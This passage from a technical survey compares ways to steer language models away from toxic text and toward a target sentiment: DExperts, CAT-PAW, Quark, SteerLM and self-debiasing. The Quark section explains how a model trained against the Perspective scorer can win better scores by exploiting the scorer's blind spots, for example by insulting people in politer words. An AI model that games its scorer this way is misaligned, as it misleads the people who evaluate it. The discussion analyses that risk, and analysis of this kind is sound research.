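The expert alone did little to reduce toxicity. Although fine-tuned on 1.4 million inoffensive comments, it still wrote something toxic for 46% of the prompts, so most of the improvement must come from the contrast with the anti-expert. The size of the expert and anti-expert had little effect on toxicity. The small pair, each a sixth the size of the base model, scored slightly better than the large pair but produced less fluent text.

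DExperts beat GeDi on both toxicity and perplexity. The version with medium guides is a fair comparison in size, since GeDi's guide was also GPT-2 Medium. The perplexity comparison is less fair because Liu and colleagues ran GeDi with its recommended settings, which include a penalty on repeated words. This penalty can push a model away from its most probable continuations, so it may account for part of GeDi's perplexity of 60. The toxicity ranking is more reliable, since the relative positions of GPT-2, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts hardly changed when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them.

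Human judges saw a smaller difference. Liu and colleagues took 120 of the prompts and showed annotators pairs of continuations, one from DExperts with large guides and one from another method. The annotators rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 10% more often than they rated it more toxic, and they found the two about equally fluent. They also rated DExperts less toxic than PPLM, DAPT and GeDi.

One would expect a modest margin here, because the annotators saw single continuations rather than the worst of 25. If all prompts carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.520 over 25 continuations would correspond to about 3 toxic continuations in 100, and 0.128 to about 1 in 180. Most pairs would then have contained no clearly toxic continuation.

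Liu and colleagues also used the large guides to steer GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's API, where they could reweight only the top 100 tokens. Toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111, about the same as with GPT-2. This showed that DExperts needs neither the base model's weights nor its full list of logits. Ada was the smallest GPT-3 model on offer, so the experiment did not show that small guides can steer a very large model. Proxy-tuning later applied the same formula to much larger models.

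### Turning prompts against their own sentiment

The sentiment experiment was harder, because many of the prompts pulled in the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues took 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, let GPT-2 Large continue each one 25 times and ran a sentiment classifier on the results. They then picked 5,000 neutral prompts, which had led to 12 or 13 positive continuations, and 2,500 negative prompts, which had led to none. Another 2,500 prompts were positive, with 24 or 25 positive continuations. The guides learned from film reviews, and the control strength was 3.2 in either direction. The table gives the percentage of continuations with the intended sentiment:

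| Method | Neutral prompts, made positive | Negative prompts, made positive | Positive prompts, made negative | Perplexity, positive target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no control | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 29.3 |
| PPLM | 52.7 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 142.1 |
| DAPT | 77.2 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 30.5 |
| CTRL | 61.8 | 18.9 | 21.0 | 43.8 |
| GeDi | 86.0 | 26.8 | 60.4 | 58.4 |
| Expert as generator | 79.8 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 64.3 |
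| DExperts, large guides | 94.5 | 36.4 | 64.0 | 45.8 |
| DExperts, small guides | 94.6 | 31.6 | 54.8 | 42.1 |

On neutral prompts, DExperts almost always produced the intended sentiment. However, when Lorandi and Belz reran it in 2026, they got only 50.5%, compared with the 95.4% they took from the original paper. On negative prompts, it succeeded in about a third of cases. The positive expert did better on these when it generated text alone, but it tended to turn every prompt into writing about films, which explains its high perplexity. Krause and colleagues had seen the same thing when GeDi's guide model generated text alone. DAPT, by contrast, stayed fluent because its extra training data came from the same kind of web pages as the prompts, but it could do little to counter a prompt's strong sentiment.

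Differences in training data do not explain DExperts' lead over GeDi. The released GeDi guide was trained on a different set of film reviews, so Liu and colleagues retrained it on the ones they had used for DExperts. Its performance fell by one or two percentage points. This supports their conclusion that combining the models' probabilities directly steers more effectively than first converting them into class probabilities, although other differences between the methods, such as GeDi's filter and its root over the text's length, could also explain the lead.

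Annotators compared the methods on 30 prompts of each kind. When the task was to continue positive prompts negatively, they preferred DExperts to GPT-2, CTRL, DAPT and PPLM in 62 to 78% of pairs. GeDi came close on sentiment, but its text was much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. When the task was to continue negative prompts positively, they rated DExperts above plain GPT-2 and every other method on sentiment, fluency and relevance.

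Negative steering was easier than positive steering, according to both the classifier scores and the annotators' ratings. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because a positive opening can turn negative at any point, while a negative opening is hard to turn positive. They add that readers may find such negative turns unexpected, so a high score for negative steering doesn't guarantee natural text.

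As a proof of concept, Liu and colleagues also tried DExperts on rewriting, replacing GPT-2 with BART, a model that reconstructs its input. With the sentiment guides and a negative $\alpha$, BART turned a sentence calling oat milk tasty and good for the environment into one calling it toxic and bad for the environment. A complaint about a restaurant with great food and rude staff became "A very nice restaurant", which reverses the complaint and omits the food and staff. The guides' scores depend only on the output so far, not on the original sentence, so they don't favour keeping its content.

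### What the guides cost

DExperts needs labelled text for both guides, and for toxicity Liu and colleagues had a great deal of it: 159,782 toxic comments and 1,401,762 non-toxic ones. For sentiment they had 4,963 positive and 4,650 negative reviews. All training and generation ran on a single graphics card:

| Guide size | Non-toxic expert | Toxic anti-expert | Positive guide | Negative guide | Generation time per continuation |
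|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 h 45 min | 18 min | 34 s | 32 s | 0.186 s |
| Medium | 7 h 6 min | 47 min | 1 min 30 s | 1 min 24 s | 0.240 s |
| Large | 14 h 35 min | 1 h 37 min | 3 min 19 s | 3 min 1 s | 0.334 s |

GPT-2 Large alone took 0.094 seconds, so DExperts made generation between 2 and 3.6 times slower. GeDi took 0.276 seconds, a little longer than DExperts with guides of the same size. The guides also require more memory. Lorandi and Belz put the storage for GPT-2 Large at about 3.2 GB and for its two large sentiment guides at about 3 GB each, so the guides nearly triple the total. These ratios are high because the large guides are as big as the model they steer.

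The sixteen hours spent training the large toxicity pair were mostly unnecessary, since the small pair took about three hours and gave a lower toxicity score. For both pairs, most of the time went into training the non-toxic expert, because there were nearly nine times as many non-toxic comments as toxic ones.

### How much data the method needs

DExperts can reduce toxicity with far less labelled data than the 1.5 million comments in its dataset. Liu and colleagues trained large guides on five amounts of text, from 40,960 to 10.24 million tokens, and measured toxicity on 1,000 prompts. The smallest amount was about 650 comments, less than 0.4% of the toxic data, and took about 3 minutes of fine-tuning. Guides trained on it reduced average maximum toxicity to about GeDi's level, which was 0.363 in the main test, and more data reduced it further.

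One person could label 650 comments in a few days, so a small team could build an anti-expert for its own definition of harmful language. The sentiment guides also needed little data, with fewer than 5,000 short reviews per class being enough for the strongest results on neutral prompts. GeDi lost only one or two points when trained on those reviews, so this isn't specific to DExperts. Small datasets can be enough because the guides start as pretrained language models, and fine-tuning mostly has to shift probabilities they already have.

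Retraining takes so little work that later researchers do it routinely. *Don't Let It Fade* (2025), a paper on diffusion language models, uses DExperts as a baseline. It retrained both the expert and the anti-expert from GPT-2 Medium and kept Liu and colleagues' control strengths of 2.0 for toxicity and 3.2 for sentiment. For topic control, it trained only an expert.

Liu and colleagues had tried the reverse, an anti-expert with no expert. The base model takes the expert's place, so $z_t^+ = z_t$ and the formula becomes

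$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\,z_t - \alpha\, z_t^-\big)$$

This version needs no examples of the wanted attribute, so detoxification no longer requires the 1.4 million non-toxic comments or the longest training run. With $\alpha = 2$ it lowered toxicity probability to 0.191, still below GeDi's 0.217. But perplexity rose to 52.02, and the continuations became more alike, with Dist-3 falling from 0.85 to 0.73.

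Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to a less effective contrast, and the algebra suggests why. With $\alpha = 2$, the formula cubes the base model's probability and divides it by the square of the anti-expert's. Cubing is equivalent to lowering the temperature to a third, which concentrates probability on a few tokens. The division is also a problem because the anti-expert was trained on online comments and the base model on web pages, so their ratio reflects that difference as well as toxicity. Liu and colleagues included a non-toxic expert trained on comments from the same source to cancel the difference.

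For sentiment, the anti-expert alone made only 4.43% of continuations positive when the prompt was negative, compared with 36.4% for the full method. On neutral prompts, the anti-expert alone made 60.7% positive. The control strength was 2.0 here instead of 3.2, which may account for some of the shortfall. The larger reason is probably that sentiment control is a different task from avoiding toxicity. Most continuations of a harmless prompt are non-toxic, but moving away from negative sentiment can produce neutral text instead of positive text. After a negative prompt, the base model also gives few positive words enough probability to be chosen once the anti-expert has suppressed the negative ones.

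### Control strength and fluency

All these results depend on the choice of $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues varied it from −3.4 to 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts and found a smooth curve in which stronger sentiment came with higher perplexity. They chose 3.2 because beyond that, sentiment gained less and less for each increase in perplexity. One of their prompts begins "Trust in automation can only evolve from". At −2.0, the continuation is a warning that people cannot trust automation once they depend on it. At −3.2, it is a claim that automation will fail because its logic is "incoherent and artificial". For toxicity, they varied $\alpha$ from 1.0 to 2.2 and saw the same pattern of stronger control with higher perplexity.

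The trade-off between reducing toxicity and keeping text fluent affects the whole family of methods. According to *DESTEIN* (2024), earlier decoding-time methods lose fluency so quickly beyond a critical strength that the text becomes unusable. With the newer decoding-time method in *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), the text also becomes less toxic and less fluent as the multiplier increases from 1 to 1.8.

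*Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to the fixed strength. A guide steers equally strongly at every position, even where the attribute doesn't fit. The paper's example uses PPLM with a military topic and the prompt "The potato". The base model is about to call the potato one of the world's first crops or foods, but the control forces in a military word, so the text calls it one of the world's first war weapons. A few words later, the text starts repeating "war".

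Their remedy, CAT-PAW, multiplies the control strength by a factor $f$ that changes from token to token. The simpler version takes a list $W$ of words related to the attribute and adds up the probabilities that the base model, before any control, gives them as the next token:

$$f = \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_{w \in W} P(w \mid x_{<t})$$

If the listed words have a total probability of 0.02 and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.01, the control strength doubles. If their total is 0.001, the strength falls to a tenth. Once the strength is already high, CAT-PAW can weaken the control but not amplify it. For sentiment, the list contains both positive and negative words, so a high total means that the text is about to express an opinion, whether positive or negative. The guide therefore has almost no influence after "The fruit", where the likely next word is "tastes", but gets its full strength or more after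 "The fruit tastes", where the likely next word is "awful".

Gu and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate $f$, using reviews in which they had automatically scored each word's relevance to sentiment. In most of their tests, the network did no better than the word list, which they attribute to noise in those scores.

The CAT-PAW experiments used DExperts with GPT-2 Medium as the base model and two prompts that make positive text unlikely, "My dog died" and "The food is awful". Without CAT-PAW, perplexity rose by about 6.5 for every ten percentage points of positivity gained. With CAT-PAW's word list, it rose by about 3. On 15 ordinary prompts the improvement was smaller, from 6.8 to 4.5. When DExperts with and without CAT-PAW were each run at their best single setting, CAT-PAW made little difference on the two hard prompts, with positivity at 64.9% instead of 64.7% and perplexity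 at 57.0 instead of 59.4.

The benefit was much clearer for toxicity. On two prompts known to provoke abuse, GPT-2 Medium had a toxicity score of 75% and a perplexity of 19.6. DExperts lowered toxicity to 29% but raised perplexity to 33.8. With CAT-PAW, toxicity was 31% and perplexity was only 20.8, close to that of the uncontrolled model. Human ratings of toxicity were nearly the same with and without CAT-PAW, at 20.5% and 20.4%. Two prompts are limited evidence, but the result fits the explanation, because most positions in a text carry no risk of abuse and need no control.

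The word list has limits. Gu and colleagues had to set $\tau$ separately for each task and model, at values from 0.0005 to 0.05, and they note that no list captures an attribute such as clickbait style. Words with several meanings, such as "tank" and "company", caused confusion in the military topic. For toxicity, relying on a list may also lose some of the benefit of DExperts' trained guides. In the sentence about the man whose advance she rejected, the choice between "her" and "his" matters, but neither word would normally appear on a list of toxic terms. If the base model gives the listed terms little probability at that point, CAT-PAW weakens the guides even though their training could have helped with the choice.

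## Quark: fine-tuning the whole model against a scorer

GeDi and DExperts leave the base model unchanged, so their guides have to run beside it whenever it generates. Quark, short for Quantized Reward Konditioning (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), instead fine-tunes the whole base model on its own output, graded by an automatic scorer. The fine-tuned model then generates alone at its normal speed.

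### The training loop

Quark starts with a base model, a set of prompts and a scorer that gives better text a higher number. The program samples a continuation for each prompt, scores it and stores it in a pool. It then sorts the pool by score and divides it into $K$ groups of equal size, called quantiles. Each group has its own reward token, a new entry in the vocabulary. The program puts each continuation's group token in front of its prompt and fine-tunes the model to predict the continuation, much as CTRL learned from control codes. After some training, it samples new continuations with the best group's token in front of the prompts, adds them to the pool, sorts the pool again and resumes training.

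In an invented example with three groups, the first round produces six continuations. The second round adds six more, all sampled from the best token, with scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40:

| | Best third | Middle third | Worst third |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0.97, 0.91 | 0.84, 0.62 | 0.35, 0.08 |
| After round 2 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 | 0.91, 0.90, 0.84, 0.70 | 0.62, 0.40, 0.35, 0.08 |

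The continuation that scored 0.91 drops from the best third to the middle third because the new samples raised the cutoff. The average of the best third rises from 0.94 to 0.96, so the best token now marks slightly better text. The bad continuations stay in the pool so that the model keeps learning to associate the worst token with bad text.

Quark's groups depend only on the order of the scores, so the dispute over what a Perspective score of 0.5 means affects its evaluation but not its training. The drawback is that sorting ignores how far apart the scores are. When most of a pool is harmless, the upper groups probably differ only in trivial ways, yet each still gets its own token.

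### The objective and its exact penalty

During training, the program picks a group $k$ at random and then a prompt $x$ with its continuation $y$ from that group's texts $\mathcal{D}^k$. It adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}^k}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r_k)\big)\right]$$

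Here $r_k$ is the group's reward token, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The first term is the ordinary language-modelling objective. The second is a penalty for moving away from the original model, and $\beta$ sets its weight. It uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and at each position is a sum over the whole vocabulary:

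$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_v p_0(v) \log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training raises the first to 0.7. If the extra probability comes from the second token, leaving 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.03. If it comes almost entirely from the third, leaving 0.7, 0.29 and 0.01, the divergence is 0.15. The penalty is heaviest when training nearly eliminates a token that the original model sometimes used.

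A version that takes less computation uses $\log(p_0/p_\theta)$ for only the token that occurs in the text. In the second case this gives −0.15, 0.03 or 2.30, depending on the token, so the estimate is very noisy. When Lu and colleagues tried this version in detoxification, perplexity was 13.86, compared with 12.72 for the exact sum and 13.29 with no penalty. Toxicity hardly differed between the three.

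### What Quark drops from PPO

The obvious alternative to Quark was proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3 models to follow instructions. Like Quark, PPO samples text, scores it and penalizes drift from the original model. It compares each score with the one predicted by a second trained network, the value function. PPO makes the text's tokens more likely if the text scored higher than predicted, and less likely if it scored lower. It also limits the size of each update to keep training stable.

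Quark doesn't need a value function, a network that often doubles the number of trainable parameters, because a text's group already shows how it compares with the rest of the pool. Quark also has no update limit to tune and no schedule for adjusting the penalty during training. It calculates the penalty exactly as part of the loss, whereas PPO subtracts an estimate of it from the score. Quark can also keep learning from samples drawn many rounds earlier, while PPO learns from fresh samples of the current model. The rest is ordinary language-model training, with regular pauses for sampling and scoring.

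Quark took the idea of telling a model which reward to aim for from the Decision Transformer, which learned from a fixed set of recorded actions and their rewards. Lu and colleagues added the repeated sampling, which mattered a lot.

### Detoxifying GPT-2 Large

For detoxification, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with five quantiles and the Perspective API as the scorer. They tested it on the same 10,000 non-toxic prompts as Liu and colleagues had used for DExperts. They also tested it on WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts for stories, which the model had not seen in training:

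| Method | Toxicity probability | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Toxicity probability, WritingPrompts | Perplexity, WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no control | 0.520 | 0.527 | 11.31 | 0.610 | 12.99 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 0.428 | 31.21 | 0.363 | 38.11 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 60.03 | 0.050 | 91.16 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 0.314 | 32.41 | 0.156 | 42.53 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 0.218 | 14.27 | 0.048 | 15.49 |
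| Quark | 0.035 | 0.196 | 12.47 | 0.018 | 14.49 |

Quark produced at least one toxic continuation for about 350 of the 10,000 prompts, compared with 440 for PPO and 1,280 for DExperts. Its lead was larger on the story prompts, so the benefit of training was not limited to one kind of prompt. Diversity fell slightly, with Dist-2 dropping from 0.85 to 0.80.

The difference between Quark and PPO is less certain than the large test set suggests, because Lu and colleagues lacked the computing power to repeat their training runs often enough for error bars. The number of prompts makes chance in the sampling a minor concern, but another training run of either method might have ended at a different level of toxicity.

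### Perspective as reward and yardstick

A more serious problem with Quark's advantage over DExperts is that Lu and colleagues used Perspective both to guide Quark's training and to score the final test. Quark could therefore learn to produce whatever text Perspective scored well, including text it scored wrongly. DExperts had no such access to the scorer. The comparison with PPO is fairer because they trained PPO against Perspective too.

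The circularity that Hartmann and colleagues object to is thus much stronger in Quark than in DExperts. They note that Perspective often misses hate speech that relies on background knowledge instead of abusive words, and that it rates reclaimed slurs as too toxic. A model trained against Perspective can improve its score by insulting people in politer words or by avoiding some groups' language altogether, and a test that uses Perspective again will count both as progress. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit the scorer's biases.

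Some of Quark's advantage over DExperts and the other older methods may also come from a change in the scorer. Lu and colleagues queried Perspective from January to May 2022 but copied the older methods' scores from Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper, and Perspective became more lenient between 2020 and 2023.

Human judges saw a much smaller difference. Lu and colleagues showed them pairs of continuations, one from Quark and one from another method, for 100 prompts from each test set. On RealToxicityPrompts, the judgments were as follows:

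| Quark compared with | Quark less toxic | Other method less toxic | Quark more fluent | Other method more fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 21% | 7% | 26% | 19% |
| GeDi | 15% | 6% | 29% | 15% |
| DExperts | 14% | 10% | 26% | 21% |
| DAPT | 12% | 12% | 23% | 18% |
| PPO | 12% | 12% | 28% | 18% |

With two pairs per prompt, 14% against 10% is about 28 pairs against 20, a difference that chance could easily produce. Lu and colleagues write that the judges found Quark less toxic than every other method, but on these prompts it tied with PPO and DAPT. On the story prompts it beat every other method, including DExperts by 16% to 7% and PPO by 15% to 8%.

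Quark and DAPT could tie even though DAPT's toxicity probability is ten times Quark's, because the judges saw single continuations, as in the human test of DExperts. By the estimate used there, DAPT would write something toxic about once in 56 continuations and Quark about once in 700.Lists of 200 pairs would therefore contain three or four toxic continuations from DAPT and probably none from Quark. A test of this size can confirm that Quark is less toxic than plain GPT-2, but it is too small to rank methods that are all rarely toxic.

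The perplexities in the main table are misleading too. Those for DAPT, GeDi and DExperts on RealToxicityPrompts come from Liu and colleagues' table, and the two teams evidently calculated perplexity differently. GPT-2 Large without control scores 11.31 in the main table but 25.45 in Liu and colleagues', so Quark's 12.47 and DExperts' 32.41 aren't on the same scale. Relative to the GPT-2 score from the same team, Quark raised perplexity by 10%, PPO by 26% and DExperts by 27%. Quark still does best, but by much less than in the raw numbers, and the judges' fluency ratings are consistent with this.

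### Sentiment and repetition

The sentiment results are more convincing, because human judges agreed with the classifier. Lu and colleagues kept the detoxification training settings and used a DistilBERT sentiment classifier as the scorer. Quark continued negative prompts positively 46.6% of the time, compared with 43.1% for PPO and 36.4% for DExperts. When the task was to continue positive prompts negatively, the success rates were 72.5%, 67.8% and 64.0% respectively. On neutral prompts the three methods were almost equal.

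The classifier again served as both the reward and the evaluation metric. But judges also rated Quark's text more positive than DExperts' in 32% of pairs and less positive in 18%. When the target was negative text, they rated Quark's more negative in 37% of pairs and less negative in 29%. Judges also favored Quark over PPO, by 16% to 6% for positive text and 37% to 21% for negative text.

A few published samples suggest that a model may pick up the subject matter of its scorer's training data along with the target sentiment. The classifier was trained on film reviews, and two of the three samples from the PPO model trained for positive sentiment drift towards film. A sentence about Americans and Western Europeans ends with a complaint about "this film", and a remark by an unnamed speaker turns to an actor in the role of Charlie. Quark's samples for the same prompts stay on topic, but three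 prompts are too few to show that it avoids the problem.

For repetition, the scorer was a formula. GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, tends to repeat itself when it always takes the most probable token. In one sample, it promotes an officer to lieutenant colonel every year from 1951 to 1963. Lu and colleagues rewarded the share of word sequences that were not repeats, multiplying the shares for sequences of two, three and four tokens:

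| Training | Diversity score | Overall human rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| Quark | 0.35 | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood training | 0.61 | 3.00 |
| Quark with unlikelihood training | 0.67 | 3.87 |

Unlikelihood training adds a term to the loss that directly lowers the probability of unwanted tokens, here repeated ones. It beat Quark, which has to learn from sampled text what the unlikelihood loss specifies directly. Combining the two worked better than either alone and scored close to the 4.07 that judges gave the original Wikipedia text. Quark is therefore most useful for properties such as toxicity, where a program can grade a finished text but nobody can specify which token was at fault.

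This also limits how precisely Quark can learn. If a sentence begins well and ends with an insult, Quark trains every word in it behind the same low-reward token. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) criticizes such coarse feedback because a sentence's meaning can change halfway through. Its method, TOLE, gives each token its own reward but still sorts rewards into quantiles.

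### Why Quark keeps its bad samples

It might seem simpler to throw away the worse samples and train only on the best ones. Lu and colleagues tested this and several other variants of the detoxification run on validation prompts:

| Source of new samples | Groups used in training | Toxicity probability | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best token (standard Quark) | All | 0.035 | 0.194 | 12.72 | 0.83 |
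| Best token | Best only | 0.014 | 0.115 | 21.92 | 0.66 |
| Original model | All | 0.183 | 0.291 | 12.53 | 0.80 |
| Model without reward tokens | Best only | 0.146 | 0.263 | 14.19 | 0.77 |

Training on the best group alone more than halved toxicity again, and this model would rank first by Perspective's score alone, but its text was much less varied. Dist-2 fell from 0.79 to 0.43, an even larger drop than in Dist-3. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the few texts in the best group.

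Sampling from the improving model mattered most for toxicity. When samples always came from the original GPT-2, toxicity probability was five times as high, because the pool never contained anything better than GPT-2's best samples. Sampling with randomly chosen reward tokens also did badly, with an average maximum toxicity of 0.286.

The last row of the table is harder to explain. That run differs from the best-group-only run in having no reward token. A token that precedes every training text carries no information, so removing it should make little difference, but toxicity probability was ten times as high without it. Lu and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the tokens are useful, but they don't explain how they could help in this case.

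The number of quantiles and the weight of the KL penalty trade toxicity against fluency, like the control strength $\alpha$ in DExperts. More quantiles make the best group more selective, which lowers toxicity but makes the text slightly less fluent. A heavier KL penalty raises toxicity and improves fluency. A developer has to choose both settings before training, whereas a DExperts user can change $\alpha$ from one sentence to the next.

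After training, the only adjustment is to change the reward token. Tokens for worse groups produce more toxic text, so someone could deliberately choose the worst one. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the bad tokens' entries before releasing a model. This would remove the easiest way to get abusive text, though anyone with the weights could still fine-tune the model to be abusive.

### What a run requires

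Quark needs no labelled corpus. It trains on prompts and the model's own continuations, which the scorer labels. But the scorer has to be available throughout training. The detoxification run sampled new text 16 times in 8,000 training steps. With one continuation for each of 85,000 prompts every time, that makes about 1.4 million texts to score.

Training for lower toxicity took about 100 GPU hours on four Quadro RTX 8000 cards, or roughly a day if all four ran throughout. Training for sentiment took about the same time, and training for less repetition took about 600 GPU hours, even though it used the smallest GPT-2. Each run produces a complete model, and the public code of Lu and colleagues comes with separate models for lower toxicity, positive sentiment, negative sentiment and less repetition. Getting text that is both non-toxic and positive would require training again with a combined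 score, and Lu and colleagues left multiple rewards to future work.

The developer also needs the base model's weights, so Quark can't work through an API the way GeDi and DExperts did with GPT-3. But generation requires only one extra token in front of the prompt, with no guide, shared vocabulary or access to logits.

The code for Quark's toxicity experiment needs a key for the Perspective API, an outside scorer, so nobody will be able to repeat the run as published once Jigsaw closes the service. Quark works with any scorer, but a different one would train the model toward a different definition of toxicity.

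### SteerLM: seven attributes in one model

A year after Quark, NVIDIA researchers built control of several attributes into one much larger model. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) began with 48,800 conversations from Open Assistant, a volunteer project whose contributors had rated each response. They kept seven of the ratings (quality, helpfulness, creativity, humor, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness) and converted each to a whole number from 0 to 9.

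They first trained a language model to predict the seven numbers for any prompt and response. This model then labelled the Open Assistant conversations afresh, along with 348,600 others that had no such ratings. Next, they fine-tuned a base model to write each response $y$ given the prompt $x$ and the list of attribute values $v$, with the loss

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,v,y)} \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

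Finally, they prompted the new model for responses of quality 9, used the prediction model to rate the responses, and fine-tuned once more on the responses with those ratings. This last step is one round of Quark's loop, except that the labels are fixed values instead of ranks within a pool and there is no KL penalty.

With a base model of 43 billion parameters, SteerLM scored slightly above ChatGPT 3.5 on 80 test questions, according to GPT-4 as the judge. Twelve human annotators also preferred it, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. More informative is how much each part contributed, with ChatGPT 3.5's score set at 100:

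| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Open Assistant without attribute values | 79.7 |
| With human attribute ratings | 96.2 |
| With a further round on top-rated responses | 98.1 |
| With predicted ratings instead of human ones | 102.7 |
| With additional conversations | 103.7 |
| With the final round of sampling | 104.2 |

The attribute values made the largest difference, since they let the model learn from poor responses without imitating them. Sampling from the model itself added only half a point in SteerLM but was essential in Quark. A likely reason is that SteerLM's data already contained good responses written by people, while Quark trained only on GPT-2's own text.

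SteerLM had only weak control over toxicity. Dong and colleagues gave it 100 prompts that had drawn very inappropriate responses from other models. Its responses had an average Perspective score of 0.063 with toxicity set to 0, and only 0.104 with toxicity set to the maximum of 9. The humor setting had a more visible effect, though on just two prompts. When asked for a good way to spend a day, the model gave a list of activities at low settings and "By spending it with you, of course!" at 9. When asked for a joke at 6 or below, it replied that it didn't know any.

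Later work from NVIDIA identified a reason why the settings may have so little effect. *HelpSteer* (2023) applied the method to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, using a 13-billion-parameter model to predict the attributes. *HelpSteer2* (2024) then pointed out that nothing in the original training checks whether a response has the requested values. The model only learns which responses went with which numbers. The revised SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses to each request and trains the model towards the distribution that Bayes' rule prescribes:

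$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(y \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, y)$$

Here $a$ stands for the requested attribute values. PPLM and GeDi apply the same rule to every token during generation, while SteerLM 2.0 uses it in training to build the result into the weights.

The missing KL penalty may also have a downside. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), which uses written comments from GPT-3.5 as feedback instead of numbers, reimplemented SteerLM for dialogue and found that it drifted far from its starting model and reached a very high perplexity. That version differed from NVIDIA's in its data and training procedure, so the result is better evidence of a risk in the general approach than of a flaw in SteerLM itself.

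### From one attribute to general post-training

SteerLM saves compute mainly by training seven attributes in one run. That run used 128 A100 graphics cards, but an eighth attribute would have required only another column of ratings. Quark would need a separate run and a separate copy of the model for each attribute, so fifty attributes would take about 5,000 GPU hours even for a model as small as GPT-2 Large.

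The general post-training of a commercial model takes this further by using instructions of every kind and responses graded for how well they follow those instructions. A request for a cheerful tone then serves the same purpose as the reward token, and the model can combine it with a request for brevity or a formal style without a separate training run for that combination. The training costs far more than one Quark run, but the developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over all users and all the attributes they request. An individual user can request another attribute by adding a few words to the prompt. PPO, which Quark was meant to simplify, became part of this process because its scorer can be a model of human preferences in general instead of a toxicity classifier.

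The saving limits users' choice, since the developer decides what they can control. Dong and colleagues left hate speech out of SteerLM's settings because they always wanted it off, and they suggested restricting other settings to users with an acceptable purpose. Anyone who needs a property the developer didn't train for or doesn't allow still has to train something or intervene during generation.

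Words in a prompt are also easier to override than a separate control. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain this with a model that has learned from both Wikipedia and Reddit. If nobody tells it which source to imitate, it has to estimate from the text so far the probability $w$ that the source is Wikipedia, and it mixes its predictions for the two sources accordingly:

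$$P(\text{next token}) = w\,P_{\text{Wikipedia}}(\text{next token}) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{Reddit}}(\text{next token})$$

Whoever writes the text therefore influences $w$, and a few sentences in the style of Reddit can lower it. Telling the model the source directly removes $w$ from the calculation. An instruction in the prompt doesn't fully achieve this, because the instruction is part of the text and later text can outweigh it.

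Their answer is to train the control from the start of pretraining and keep it out of the text. Their model, Mancelle-3B, has a vocabulary of 844 features and receives a list of those that the next stretch of text should or should not have. A separate network processes the list, and the part of the model that generates text can take input from this network but can't change it. The features came from the internal activations of an existing language model, so the researchers didn't have to decide in advance what users might want to control. A user can also describe a new attribute in one sentence, which the system translates into a combination of features without retraining the model.

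Castillo and colleagues report that their method steers output more strongly than prompts or changes to internal activations do on comparable open models, and that it better resists hostile prompts. Their larger model differs from the open models in many ways besides its control channel, so the better evidence comes from a 400-million-parameter version, which also beat an ordinary model of the same size trained with the same recipe. But the method can't be added to a finished model. It requires pretraining one from scratch, which takes much more computation than Quark's day on four graphics cards.

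## Self-debiasing, PREADD and classifier-free guidance: contrast by prompt alone

DExperts trains two extra models because it needs two next-token distributions to compare. A single language model can supply both if it processes the same text under two different prompts. Putting a sentence about threats before the text makes threatening words more probable, and the size of that change for each token can replace the difference between expert and anti-expert. This requires no labeled text or trained guide model, and the vocabularies always match because both distributions come from the same model.

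### A prompt that invites the unwanted text

This only works if the model can tell what counts as a threat. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) tested that first in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*. They gave a model a text followed by a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. For each of six attributes that Perspective scores, they used 20,000 texts written by GPT-2, half with the highest Perspective scores and half with the lowest. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance on any attribute. On average, GPT-2 XL was right 72.7% of the time and Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 was right 87.3% of the time.

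Their control method, self-debiasing, uses this knowledge during generation. The model runs once on the text $x$ and once on the text with an invitation in front, for example "The following text contains rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language:". For each candidate token $w$, the program subtracts the second probability from the first:

$$\Delta(w) = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid \text{invitation}, x)$$

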